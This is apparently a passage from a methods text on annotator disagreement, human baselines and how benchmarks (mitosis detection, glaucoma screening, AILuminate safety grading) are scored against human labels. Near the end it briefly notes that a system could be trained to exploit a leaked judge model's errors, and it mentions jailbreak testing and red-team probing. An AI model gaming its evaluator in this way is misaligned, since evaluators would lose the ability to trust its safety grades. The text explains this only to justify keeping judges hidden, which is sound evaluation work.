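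Two of the pathologists searched the slides independently, and the second could not see the first one's marks. The organisers gave them no common definition of a mitosis and told them to use their everyday criteria. One marked 1,088 objects and the other 1,599, but only 649 of the marks matched. Their Dice score was therefore $2 \times 649/(1{,}088 + 1{,}599)$, or 0.483.

The other two pathologists then examined the 1,389 objects that only one of the original two had marked, discussed them and accepted 508. This brought the reference set to 1,157 mitoses, each supported by at least two experts. But the panel did not search the slides for mitoses that both original pathologists might have missed. Any such mitosis could not enter the reference set, and a system that found it would lose points.

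Much of the difference in the counts came from a few patients. For one test patient, one pathologist marked a single mitosis and the other marked 37, and the panel's decisions left 16 in the reference set. Veta and colleagues attribute much of the gap to objects that are hard to judge without refocusing the microscope, which a digital slide scanned at one depth does not allow. They also suspect that the pathologists' institutions counted differently. Earlier work had found that mitosis counts are reproducible after rigorous training in a strict protocol, so a shared definition and training might have reduced this difference, but they would not have solved the focus problem.

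The best system, from the Swiss research institute IDSIA, scored an F1 of 0.611 on the test set, and the runner-up scored 0.483. The two original pathologists had a Dice score of 0.566 against each other on the same images. Because F1 and Dice are the same calculation here, Veta and colleagues conclude that the winner's error rate was comparable to the agreement between pathologists. The comparison is loose because the system was scored against the consensus and the pathologists against each other. The pathologists scored 0.796 and 0.773 against the consensus, but those scores are inflated because their own marks helped create it.

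Many of the winning system's 208 false alarms looked like real mitoses, so the organisers had two of the four pathologists label them again, mixed in random order with the 533 reference mitoses from the test set. The pathologists labelled 61 of the false alarms as mitoses, but they confirmed only 379 (71%) of the reference mitoses, so the new labels were hardly more trustworthy than the old ones.

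The published counts imply that the pathologists confirmed about 81% of the reference mitoses that the system had found, but only 55% of those it had missed. Many of the system's apparent misses were therefore cells that the pathologists doubted. Veta and colleagues were testing a chemical stain that marks dividing cells, which could replace some of these judgements with a measurement.

### Keeping every label

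A reference set of 1,157 mitoses gives the same label to a cell that everyone recognised and to one that a panel accepted after an argument. Plank argues that organisers should publish each annotator's labels, along with information about the annotators, and stop judging systems only against a single answer. Researchers can then score a system on how well it predicts the distribution of labels. She cites a study of sentence pairs that found plausible variation in the labels for at least 20% of the data.

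The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) challenges apply this idea. The first, in 2021, combined six existing data sets of text and images. The second, in 2023, covered subjective tasks such as recognising misogyny and hate speech, and 30 groups submitted predictions. In 2025, 15 teams worked on four text tasks, including detecting irony and sarcasm. The teams could predict the share of annotators who would choose each label, or the label each annotator would choose.

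For irony, the organisers compared shares using the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the differences over all the labels. If 60% of annotators find a reply ironic and a system predicts 80%, the distance is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. For rating scales, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also depends on how far apart the ratings are. If everyone said 5, predicting a 4 gives a smaller distance than predicting a 1.

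The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. On irony, the average distance between its predicted label distributions and the actual ones was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution. Its advantage was smaller when predicting individual annotators' labels. It got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Leonardelli and colleagues report that no other team did significantly better than this second baseline. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show whether a system could predict the judgements of new people.

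A distribution from a handful of annotators is also a rough estimate. The irony data had about five annotators per case. If 60% of the wider population would call a reply ironic, a system that predicted exactly 60% would still differ from the labels of five randomly chosen people by 0.33 on average.

Some tasks have one right answer, regardless of how annotators vote. The painkiller advice for the user with liver disease was dangerous even though two of the three nurses accepted it, and a system that predicts their split has not identified the advice as dangerous. A clinic or a content filter also has to make one decision, which can be tested directly against a single label.

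Beigman Klebanov and Beigman go further and recommend testing only on cases where all the annotators agreed. They argue that nobody can yet say which answer to a hard case is right, so including hard cases adds luck to the scores. They calculate that if 125 of 900 agreed labels were coin tosses, two equally good programs could differ by up to 35 answers. Plank objects that dropping disputed cases wastes data. Dropping them also makes the test easier than the real task, which is a serious fault if people disagree about harm. An organiser can avoid much of this dispute by publishing both kinds of label, as LeWiDi does, so others can score systems either way.

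### More cases or more annotators

Every extra label on one case uses money that could have paid for a label on another. If the patients' association can afford 900 labels, it could have three nurses label each of 300 replies or one nurse label each of 900. Dorner and Hardt prove that if the goal is to find the better of two systems on a yes/no task, and the budget is large enough, it is best to buy one label per case.

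Label errors shrink the measured gap between two systems. If annotators are right with probability $q$, and their errors are unrelated to the systems' errors, the expected gap is the true gap multiplied by $2q - 1$. With $q = 0.9$, a single label preserves 80% of the gap and a majority of three preserves 94.4%. But tripling the number of cases reduces chance variation by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$. The gap is therefore almost 1.5 times as large relative to chance variation with 900 cases labeled once as with 300 cases labeled three times.

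The advantage can disappear if new cases are expensive to obtain, if the label errors systematically favour the worse system, or if label quality drops. Clifford argues that label quality in medicine falls as data sets grow, because experts cannot check everything. In the example, the larger set would lose its advantage if the single labels were right less than about 77% of the time. The association would also need several nurses to label at least a sample of the replies, because it could not measure agreement from single labels alone.

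*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports spreading a labeling budget over more items. In its experiments, rating a set of documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted a whole panel's labels from a few of them. On one collection of emotional speech, the first extra label on a case reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the next by only 0.221. Spreading the labels over more cases did better in all 15 simulated budgets, and significantly better in 14.

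By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found, in simulations based on seven data sets, that collecting as many as 100 responses per case could make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more cases. The results probably differ because Dorner and Hardt assume one correct label per case, while this study treats the variation between responses as part of what it measures.

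The number of labels needed also depends on the metric. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), some metrics that are sensitive to the distribution of labels could detect a difference with 1,000 labels in total, but they needed 40 to 100 on each case. That leaves only 10 to 25 cases, very few to represent everything a system might meet in use. For accuracy and several other metrics, changing the statistical method used to resample the data raised the required total from 500 labels to 2,500.

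An organiser can also choose the number of annotators case by case. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) collected about 20 labels for each of a set of possible paraphrases in news interviews, then simulated cheaper ways of recruiting annotators. Adding annotators to a case until enough of them agreed gave better results for the cost than using a fixed number. This approach needed an average of about 6.8 annotators per case to meet the study's targets, which included matching the majority of the full set of labels at least 90% of the time. It concentrates spending on cases where people differ, but recruitment stops early whenever the first few annotators make the same mistake.

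## What annotator disagreement implies about the highest possible score

A system can match an annotator's labels more often than a second annotator does, as a short calculation shows. Researchers often assume otherwise and treat inter-rater agreement as a limit on how well any system can do. On that assumption, if two people give the same label on only 82% of cases, no system could match either of them on more than 82%.

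### The claim and its origin

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made the claim their main hypothesis in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. They studied 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, which 83 native speakers had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice so that the researchers could measure agreement. They then trained classifiers on the labels and scored both people and classifiers with Krippendorff's alpha.

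The Polish classifier improved until it had about 150,000 training tweets. It peaked at 0.536, just below the annotators' agreement of 0.571. The Slovenian classifier peaked at 0.459, against agreement of 0.485. The English classifier had reached only 0.516, against agreement of 0.613, and the researchers expected more labels to help. They concluded that once a classifier comes close to the annotators' agreement, further labelling is not worth the money until people start tweeting about something new.

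Some of their own results don't fit this limit. The Bulgarian classifier scored 0.378 and the annotators 0.367, and the German classifier beat the annotators' 0.344 even with little training data. Mozetič and colleagues respond that agreement below about 0.4 is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. Poor labelling may well explain the German result, since two people, one much more consistent than the other, labelled over 90% of those tweets. But on a second measure, based on F1, the Polish and Slovenian classifiers also scored higher than their annotators. The classifiers may also have plateaued because nearly all of them used support vector machines and had reached the limit of that method.

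The idea that annotator disagreement limits the highest possible score goes back at least to Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*. These programs decide which meaning of a word a writer intended, such as whether "bank" refers to money or a river. To estimate an upper bound, Gale and colleagues assumed that unreliable human judgements limit how well anyone can *measure* performance. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote this passage and similar ones from five other papers. One of those five papers treats average agreement as an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier. That is a much stronger claim, because someone could build an excellent system even if poor labels prevented an organiser from recognising it.

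### The ceiling for yes/no labels

Suppose every case has a true answer, yes or no, and each annotator gives it with probability $p$. Suppose also that the annotators' errors are unrelated to one another and to the errors of the system. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A perfect system matches an annotator whenever that annotator is right, so its expected score against one annotator's labels is $p$. This is the *ceiling*, the highest expected score a perfectly correct system can get against imperfect reference labels. With $p = 0.9$, the annotators agree on 82% of cases and the ceiling is 90%.

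An imperfect system can score a point in two ways. It can be right when the annotator is right, or wrong when the annotator is wrong. If its true accuracy is $a$, its expected score is

$$s = ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

A system that is right 95% of the time would score 86% against these annotators, which is above their agreement with each other. Subtracting $A$ from $s$ shows when this happens:

$$s - A = (a-p)(2p-1)$$

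If the annotators do better than guessing, the system's score is higher than their agreement with each other exactly when the system is more accurate than they are. Their agreement is therefore the expected score of a system as accurate as one annotator.

Better reference labels raise the ceiling. For a majority vote of three annotators, the ceiling is the accuracy of the majority, $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$.

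| Accuracy of each annotator | Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling against one annotator | Ceiling against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97.2% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 99.3% |

An organiser observes $A$ but not $p$. Solving the first equation for $p$, and assuming that the annotators are right more often than wrong, gives

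$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

When agreement is high, the annotators' error rate is roughly half their rate of disagreement, because each disagreement means one of the two was wrong. In the invented challenge, pairs of nurses agreed on an average of 90% of the replies. The formula gives an accuracy of 94.7% for each nurse and 99.2% for the majority. The winner scored 87%, and solving the second equation for $a$, with the majority's accuracy in place of $p$, gives it a true accuracy of 87.6%. If the assumptions hold, errors in the labels lowered the winner's score by less than one percentage point, and nearly all of its lost points were due to its own mistakes.

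Annotators are rarely equally good. With three of them, the organiser can estimate each one's accuracy separately, because for any two annotators $i$ and $j$

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Suppose the first and second annotators agree on 86% of cases, the first and third on 77%, and the second and third on 74%. The left-hand sides are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. This gives $2p_1 - 1 = \sqrt{0.72 \times 0.54/0.48} = 0.9$, so the first annotator is right 95% of the time. The same steps give 90% for the second and 80% for the third.

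The ceiling is an average over possible test sets, and a system can exceed it by luck on a single set. On 300 cases with a ceiling of 90%, a perfect system's score would typically vary by 1.7 percentage points, so 92% would not be surprising.

### The ceiling for ratings on a scale

Annotators often give ratings on a scale, and organisers then tend to measure how closely a system's ratings correlate with theirs. Suppose each rating is $X = T + E$. Here $T$ is the value a reply deserves, and $E$ is random error, which is unrelated to $T$ and to the errors of other annotators. The *reliability* of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between replies:

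$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Two annotators' ratings have only $T$ in common, so their covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(T)$. Each set of ratings has variance $\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)$, so the correlation between them is $r$. An organiser can therefore estimate reliability by correlating two sets of ratings.

A perfect system returns $T$ itself, without the error. Its correlation with one annotator is

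$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)\big)}} = \sqrt{r}$$

If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.64, the highest correlation a system can reach with either annotator is 0.8. The annotators' correlation is lower because both people's errors reduce it, whereas only one person's errors reduce the correlation between an error-free system and an annotator. Averaging three annotators' ratings cuts the error variance to a third, which raises the reliability of the reference to 0.84 and the system's highest possible correlation to 0.92.

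This calculation cannot separate the value a reply deserves from the opinion the annotators share. If they all give blunt replies higher danger ratings, that habit becomes part of $T$, and a system has to imitate it to reach 0.8.

### Systems that beat the annotators' agreement

Boguslav and Cohen looked for any source that established annotator agreement as an upper limit on system scores. Neither they nor a professional literature search service found one, and none of the papers that stated the limit cited evidence for it. They found six papers reporting a total of 20 language-processing systems that scored above the annotators' agreement. In those cases, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

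These numbers don't show how often systems score above annotator agreement, because the search kept only papers in which one had. Some of the comparisons are also uneven, because papers commonly report kappa for the annotators and F1 for the system. The two are close only when chance agreement is near zero, as in picking out phrases from a long text. If two annotators each call 50 of 100 cases unsafe, and 45 of those cases are the same, their kappa is 0.80 but their F1 is 0.90. A system no better than either annotator could appear to beat them by 0.10. In one of the six papers, on detecting deception in real trials, the annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20, so even a weak system could exceed it.

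A contest on finding events and times in clinical notes provides stronger evidence. Many systems scored at least as high as the agreement between two annotators, and a few also exceeded the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the problem of mixed measures by simulating annotators and scoring the model and the annotators the same way. Each case was a number $x$ drawn from a bell curve, and each of two annotators answered yes with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training cases and all 100 test cases. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels. Over 100 repetitions, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58. Kappa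 was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators.

The model in the simulation exceeded the agreement rate between annotators because it was consistent, since the simulation has no true answers. If each annotator says yes to a case 70% of the time, two annotators agree on it with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, but a system that always says yes matches each of them 70% of the time. In general, if a share $q$ of annotators would give the more popular of two labels, a system that always gives that label scores $q$, which is never less than the annotators' agreement rate of $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Agreement between annotators is therefore not an upper limit on a system's score, even for questions of taste, where nobody can be more accurate than anyone else.

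In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues ran 54 combinations of conditions 400 times each. They varied how consistent the annotators were, how far the annotators' thresholds for saying yes differed, and how much of the information behind their decisions was missing from the model's data. They also made some of the models answer partly at random. In 46 combinations, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Differences between the annotators' thresholds increased this advantage, because the model learned a compromise between them. In seven of the eight exceptions, the model answered partly at random. In the eighth, very consistent annotators with identical thresholds relied on information that the model lacked.

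That last exception may explain why so many people have believed in the limit. For decades, language software missed much of what a human reader notices, so its scores were usually lower than the agreement between annotators. Among the systems that did not beat the annotators in Boguslav and Cohen's collection, the median score was 0.59 and the median agreement was 0.76. Agreement also helps predict a system's score, since clear cases are easier for both people and software. In the first simulation, the correlation between agreement and the model's score was 0.48.

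The belief that annotator agreement sets the highest possible score can waste good test data. Richie and colleagues give the example of Hill and colleagues, who in 2015 created a new collection of word pairs labelled for similarity, partly because software had already reached the level of annotator agreement on the older collections. Those older collections could still have distinguished better systems from worse ones.

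### Bounds that do not need independent errors

The formulas for yes/no labels assume that annotators make unrelated errors, but real annotators tend to struggle with the same cases. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) replaces this assumption with weaker ones and derives bounds instead of exact values. The bounds also hold for tasks with more than two labels.

Their first bound limits the accuracy of the annotators. It assumes that an annotator is at least as likely to be right on cases that another annotator gets right as on cases in general. The probability that both are right is then at least $p^2$, if both have accuracy $p$. They agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both are wrong, so $A \ge p^2$ and

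$$p \le \sqrt{A}$$

Agreement of 82% implies that the annotators are right at most 90.6% of the time, because $\sqrt{0.82} \approx 0.906$. This limit applies to the accuracy of people choosing labels and is different from the ceiling of $\sqrt{r}$ on a system's correlation with ratings.

The second bound, on the system's accuracy, assumes that when the reference label is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the wrong one. If so, the system loses at least as many points for correct answers marked wrong as it gains for errors marked right, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its score. A score above $\sqrt{A}$ therefore indicates that the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

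Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten crowdworkers named the most common colour in each of 100 images of coloured objects, and the most common shape in each of another 100. The average worker was right about the shape 54.2% of the time, and 58.6% of the time on images that another worker had got right, so the first assumption held. The second also held. But these tasks are an easy test, because the assumptions matter most when people share a misconception, and people who miscount shapes are unlikely to have learned the same wrong rule.

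They then applied the bounds to published results. In one data set, five annotators had each judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and their accuracy could be at most about 87.9%. The best system they examined scored 91.9% on 10,000 test pairs, and they calculated a probability of more than 99.9% that it was more accurate than the average annotator. For labelling texts as positive or negative, the best system scored 97.1% against a bound of 93.9%, but with only 1,821 test cases they could guarantee at most a 62% probability that it was more accurate than the average annotator. With five labels instead of two, the best system scored 59.1%, below the bound of 66.0%. That result is inconclusive, because the annotators' actual accuracy could have been well below the bound.

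"Superhuman" is a strong word for these findings, because the comparison is with a single average annotator, and a panel or a specialist might still do better. The probabilities also depend on assumptions that nobody had checked for these data sets. Xu and colleagues recommend checking these assumptions with a small number of labels from a more trustworthy source, and using more annotators than there are possible labels.

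### When annotators share an error

Suppose that all the annotators in a challenge learned the same outdated rule about a drug and so give the same wrong label on 10% of cases. On the other 90%, each is right nine times out of ten, and their errors are independent. A perfect system never matches them on the first group and matches each of them on 90% of the second, for a score of 81%. A system that has learned the outdated rule but is right about everything else scores 91%.

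| System | True accuracy | Score against one annotator | Score against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 81% | 87.5% |
| Copies the shared error | 90% | 91% | 97.5% |

The copying system, which has the dangerous habit, scores 10 points higher than the perfect system. Adding annotators would not reduce this lead. With a very large panel, the perfect system's score would approach 90% and the copying system's would approach 100%.

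The organiser would not see this problem in the agreement figures. The annotators agree on all the cases in the first group and on 82% of the rest, or 83.8% overall. Applied to that overall rate, the formula for independent errors gives each annotator an accuracy of 91.1%, but the true figure is 81%. The perfect system scores below the annotators' agreement rate, so a reader who took that rate as the human level would judge the system worse than a person.

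The second bound from Xu and colleagues also fails here. The majority label is wrong on about 12.5% of cases, and the copying system repeats the error on most of them. Under the bound, the system's accuracy should be at least its score of 97.5%, but it is only 90%.

A system can learn such an error without seeing the test labels if the same people, or people with the same training, labelled its training data. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe two studies from 2008. Reidsma and op den Akker found that a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator's test labels than with another's. Reidsma and Carletta found that random errors in the test labels often made a classifier look worse than it was. When an annotator overused one category, the classifier often looked better than it was, because it had learned to overuse the same category.

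Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, distrusts any system that outscores a realistic simulation of a human. He used 343 web pages that several people had rated for how controversial they were. In each simulation, he drew a "true" label and a "human" answer for every page from the ratings people had given. He then scored the answers by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen controversial page above an uncontroversial one. His method works with any measure, including many for which no simple formula exists.

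Foley simulated a human by drawing both the truth and the answer at random from a page's ratings. The median score was 0.852, and the best published system had scored 0.856. Foley concluded that researchers could no longer use the collection to tell whether a new system was better. But the simulated human is inconsistent, so a system can legitimately beat it by always giving each page's most common rating. The result also depends heavily on the simulation. Using the average rating as the truth raised the median to 0.890, and a cruder model based only on the overall rate of agreement lowered it to 0.639. Foley's suspicion is still justified in one respect, since a score above human level could come from better judgement or from imitating the annotators' shared habits, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

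To find out, an organiser needs evidence from outside the group of annotators. A doctor trained in another country could relabel a sample of cases, or the organiser could compare the labels with later test results. The most informative cases are those where a strong system disagrees with a unanimous panel. In the example, the perfect system would disagree with a unanimous panel of three on every case that involves the outdated rule and almost no others.

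### How challenges compare systems with people

Raw scores are hard to interpret, so some organisers have a second person do the task and scale the scores to that person's result. SLIVER07, a contest in outlining the liver on CT scans that began at a MICCAI workshop in 2007, did this, as did PROMISE12, a later contest in outlining the prostate on MRI scans. According to *Designing image segmentation studies*, one experienced reader drew the PROMISE12 reference outlines and another checked them. A graduate student without clinical training then outlined the prostates too. The organisers converted four measures to a common scale on which a perfect match with the reference scores 100 and the student scores 85, as *Artificial intelligence for prostate MRI* explains, and averaged the results.

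The common scale lets organisers combine an overlap score with a distance in millimetres. If the scale is linear, a system whose outline is off by 2 millimetres scores 90 when the student's is off by 3. If the student had been off by only 1.5 millimetres, the same system would have scored 80. A score above 85 means a system came closer to the expert's outline than this particular student did, but it is little evidence of how the system compares with a radiologist.

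The student took no part in drawing the reference, so the score of 85 is a true human baseline. But PROMISE12 had only one reference outline per scan. *Challenge of prostate MRI segmentation on T2-weighted images* criticises this, because judging an algorithm against experts requires knowing how much the experts differ.

AIROGS, a 2022 challenge in detecting glaucoma from photographs of the eye, compared systems with the people who had labelled the data. *AIROGS* (de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues, 2023) describes the labelling of about 113,000 images from 500 screening centres. Ninety eye specialists and optometrists took an entrance test, and 30 passed. The organisers later removed those whose work fell below a set standard, which left 20. Two graders labelled each eye independently. If they agreed, their label became the reference label, and if not, one of two glaucoma specialists decided.

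The organisers measured human performance without the two specialists, whose decisions were by definition correct on every disputed image. The remaining graders detected 86% of the eyes that needed referral and correctly cleared 94% of the others. The best system detected 85% and correctly cleared 95%. De Vente and colleagues concluded that it performed about as well as the experts.

Excluding the specialists removed only the most obvious part of the problem. Whenever two graders agreed, their own label became the reference, and both scored a point even if they were wrong. The yes/no model gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Suppose two graders and an adjudicator are each right 90% of the time and err independently. The graders disagree on 18% of cases, and one of them loses a point each time, so on average each scores 91%. A new grader or an AI system with the same accuracy, but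 no part in creating the labels, would score only 87.8%. The system would therefore appear about three points worse than the original graders despite being equally accurate.

AIROGS may therefore have underestimated its best systems. But the systems had trained on labels from the same graders and may have picked up their shared habits, which would raise the systems' scores. The published figures don't show which effect was larger. Similar doubts apply to recognising photographs too poor to judge, where the graders' kappa was 0.85 and the best system's was 0.82. The graders helped make the labels, which could account for a lead this small, though the systems were also at a disadvantage because they had trained without any such photographs.

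### Matching the human figure to the system figure

A comparison between a system and a person is fair only if both are scored on the same cases, with the same measure and against equally good reference labels, and the person did not help make those labels. Each human score should therefore be compared only with the system score obtained under the same conditions.

| Human figure | System figure to compare it with |
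|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | The system's average score against each annotator separately |
| Each annotator's score against the consensus of the others | The system's score against those same consensus labels |
| The score of new annotators against the full consensus | The system's score against the full consensus |

The most common mistake is to compare a system's score against the annotators' consensus with the agreement between two individual annotators. If the annotators and the system are each right 90% of the time and err independently, two annotators agree on 82% of cases, while the system matches the majority vote of three annotators on 87.8%. The system therefore appears almost six points better than the annotators, although it is only as accurate as they are. The organisers of AMIDA13, the mitosis-detection challenge, made this comparison for the challenge's winning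 system.

The method in the second row of the table needs no extra labelling if the organiser has kept every annotator's labels. With five annotators, the organiser leaves out one, takes the majority label of the other four, and scores both the omitted person and the system against it. The organiser repeats this for each annotator and averages the results. Four people can split evenly, so the organiser needs to set a rule for ties in advance. With only three annotators, leaving one out makes ties common, and the method in the first row is simpler.

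New annotators cost more, but they allow the organiser to keep the best available reference labels. In PANDA, for example, general pathologists graded biopsies that specialists had already labelled. The organiser also has to say who the new annotators are, because a system that matches crowdworkers may still fall well short of a specialist. None of these comparisons can reveal an error that the new annotators share with the old ones.

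## Safety tasks scored against human judgement

A label such as "harmful" or "policy violation" records a judgement that a response broke a rule, so it depends on the rule's wording and on who applied it. Annotators who outline a tumour, by contrast, are trying to describe something that exists whether or not they find it.

### What the label depends on

The painkiller reply from the invented challenge could get opposite labels under two sensible standards. If asked whether the reply is dangerous, a nurse who notices the user's liver disease will say yes. AILuminate, the safety benchmark that supplied questions for the enclave pilot, has a narrower rule. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes medical advice as a violation if it is unqualified, meaning it has no disclaimer, so the same dose followed by "check with your doctor first" could pass. The nurse's question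 is closer to what the patients' association cares about, but annotators can apply the disclaimer rule without medical training and are more likely to agree on the result.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a code of conduct for chatbots, written with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. The code forbids things that many users enjoy, including unsolicited praise, claims to have feelings, and attempts to prolong a conversation beyond what the user came for. A chatbot that calls a user's poem brilliant without being asked would break this code but would not fall under any of AILuminate's hazards. A statement that a model "violated policy in 20% of cases" therefore means little unless the reader knows which policy was used.

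### How people disagree about harm

Even under one standard, a single reference label can hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon and colleagues estimated how often each annotator would change their own answer if asked again, and removed that inconsistency to estimate each person's stable opinion. When they scored a classifier of toxic comments against these individual opinions instead of the combined label, the area under the curve fell from 0.95 to 0.73. Some drop is unavoidable for any classifier that gives everyone the same answer. If two-thirds of people firmly believe a comment is toxic and the rest firmly believe it isn't, either answer will contradict somebody.

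Researchers at Google published the DICES dataset in 2023 to make this kind of disagreement easier to study. One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 people rated every conversation, for a total of 43,050 ratings. The dataset also records each annotator's gender, age group, education and ethnicity, and includes a separate label from safety experts. The standard error of the share who find a reply unsafe is at most 4.5 percentage points with 123 annotators, but can be as high as 29 points with three nurses.

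Oesterling and colleagues studied why annotators disagree without asking them, since people often cannot explain their own decisions accurately. They looked for the same causes that could divide the three nurses: a misunderstood task, an ambiguous rule, or a real difference in values. For each annotator, they trained a small model to predict that person's labels from features of the text, such as a mention of a weapon or a change of subject by the chatbot. The model predicts that a text is safe unless some combination of features counts against it. Comparing two annotators' models shows which features bother one person but not the other.

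As a test, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to label texts as if weapons were an acceptable subject, and then as if drugs were. The small models correctly recovered the difference. In the same part of the study, five language models labelled replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and pairs of them gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the replies. This figure covers only models, but the researchers infer that people would probably disagree more often, because earlier work found that language models disagree less than people do on safety tasks.

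Some DICES annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better instructions would fix that. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting or refusing the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the annotators' objections were reasonable, and the rule did not clearly cover these cases. More training would not help until someone decided what the rule should be.

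Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups of annotators. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot answered warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older annotators to call this unsafe. In another, college-educated annotators objected to a chatbot that suggested tea for a cough, while annotators with a high school education or less accepted it. These conversations were picked out from many comparisons, so they suggest differences to investigate but don't establish general patterns by generation or education. Oesterling and colleagues make no causal claim. They show that most groups called some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe. Training or scoring a system on the majority label discards those objections.

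### AILuminate, from hazard to grade

MLCommons starts with a written standard that defines twelve hazards. Five are physical, including violent crime and self-harm. Five are non-physical, including defamation and breaches of privacy. The other two are sexual content and specialised advice. MLCommons aims to leave annotators as little freedom as possible in applying the definitions. For example, a reply counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

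For each language, the benchmark has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test, according to the MLCommons overview. Each prompt is a single message written to imitate a malicious or vulnerable user. The organisers put the hidden prompts to a system and record its responses. A set of *judge models*, language models used in place of human annotators, then labels the responses that break the standard.

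insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that developers do not see the hidden prompts or the judge models in advance. Hiding the judge matters as much as hiding the prompts, because a developer with a copy of the judge could train a system until the judge stopped flagging its responses, and some of the improvement would come from exploiting the judge's errors.

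The grade compares a system's violations with those of a reference system, which combines the results of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column shows what each grade would require if the reference system violated the standard in 2% of its responses, or 240 out of 12,000.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |
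| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | Fewer than 120 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | Fewer than 12 |

In the results for version 1.0, four of the 15 systems were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was Excellent. Two Mistral models rated Fair on their own rose to Good when a filter moderated their output, so the grade applies to the whole product, not only the model inside it. A "Good" grade means that a system does about as well as the best small open models of its day. It does not define an acceptable number of violations, and MLCommons warns that it does not mean the system is free of risk.

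The judge models are openly available safety classifiers that MLCommons combined and fine-tuned to reach a certain confidence in the grades. The results page lists evaluator error, the choice of prompts and variation in a system's responses as sources of what it calls substantial uncertainty, but it does not report how often the judge models agree with human annotators.

Small errors by the judge could change a system's grade. Suppose the reference system truly violates the standard in 2% of responses and a rival does so in 0.8%. The rival's rate is 0.4 times the reference rate, so it should be graded Very Good. If the judge catches every violation but also flags 1% of acceptable responses, the measured rates become 2.98% and 1.79%. The ratio rises to 0.6, and the rival gets only Good. No system could earn Excellent, because false alarms alone would produce about 120 violations.

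In June 2026, MLCommons listed version 1.0 as its safety benchmark, although version 1.1 had added French in February 2025. It also listed a draft benchmark, version 0.5, for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned grades of Good or Very Good for ordinary use, and that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. A grade therefore also depends on how hard the prompt writers tried to bypass the safeguards.

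### Human assessors in the ARIA pilot

Human annotators could in principle replace AILuminate's judge models, but it would take 9,000 hours for three people to spend a minute each on every response if 15 systems gave 12,000 responses each. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology did use people in a much smaller exercise, the pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications. One task was to discuss television series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for guarding confidential information.

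Testers checked whether each application could do what its developer claimed, tried to break its safeguards, and used it as an ordinary person might. Human assessors then labelled the conversations.

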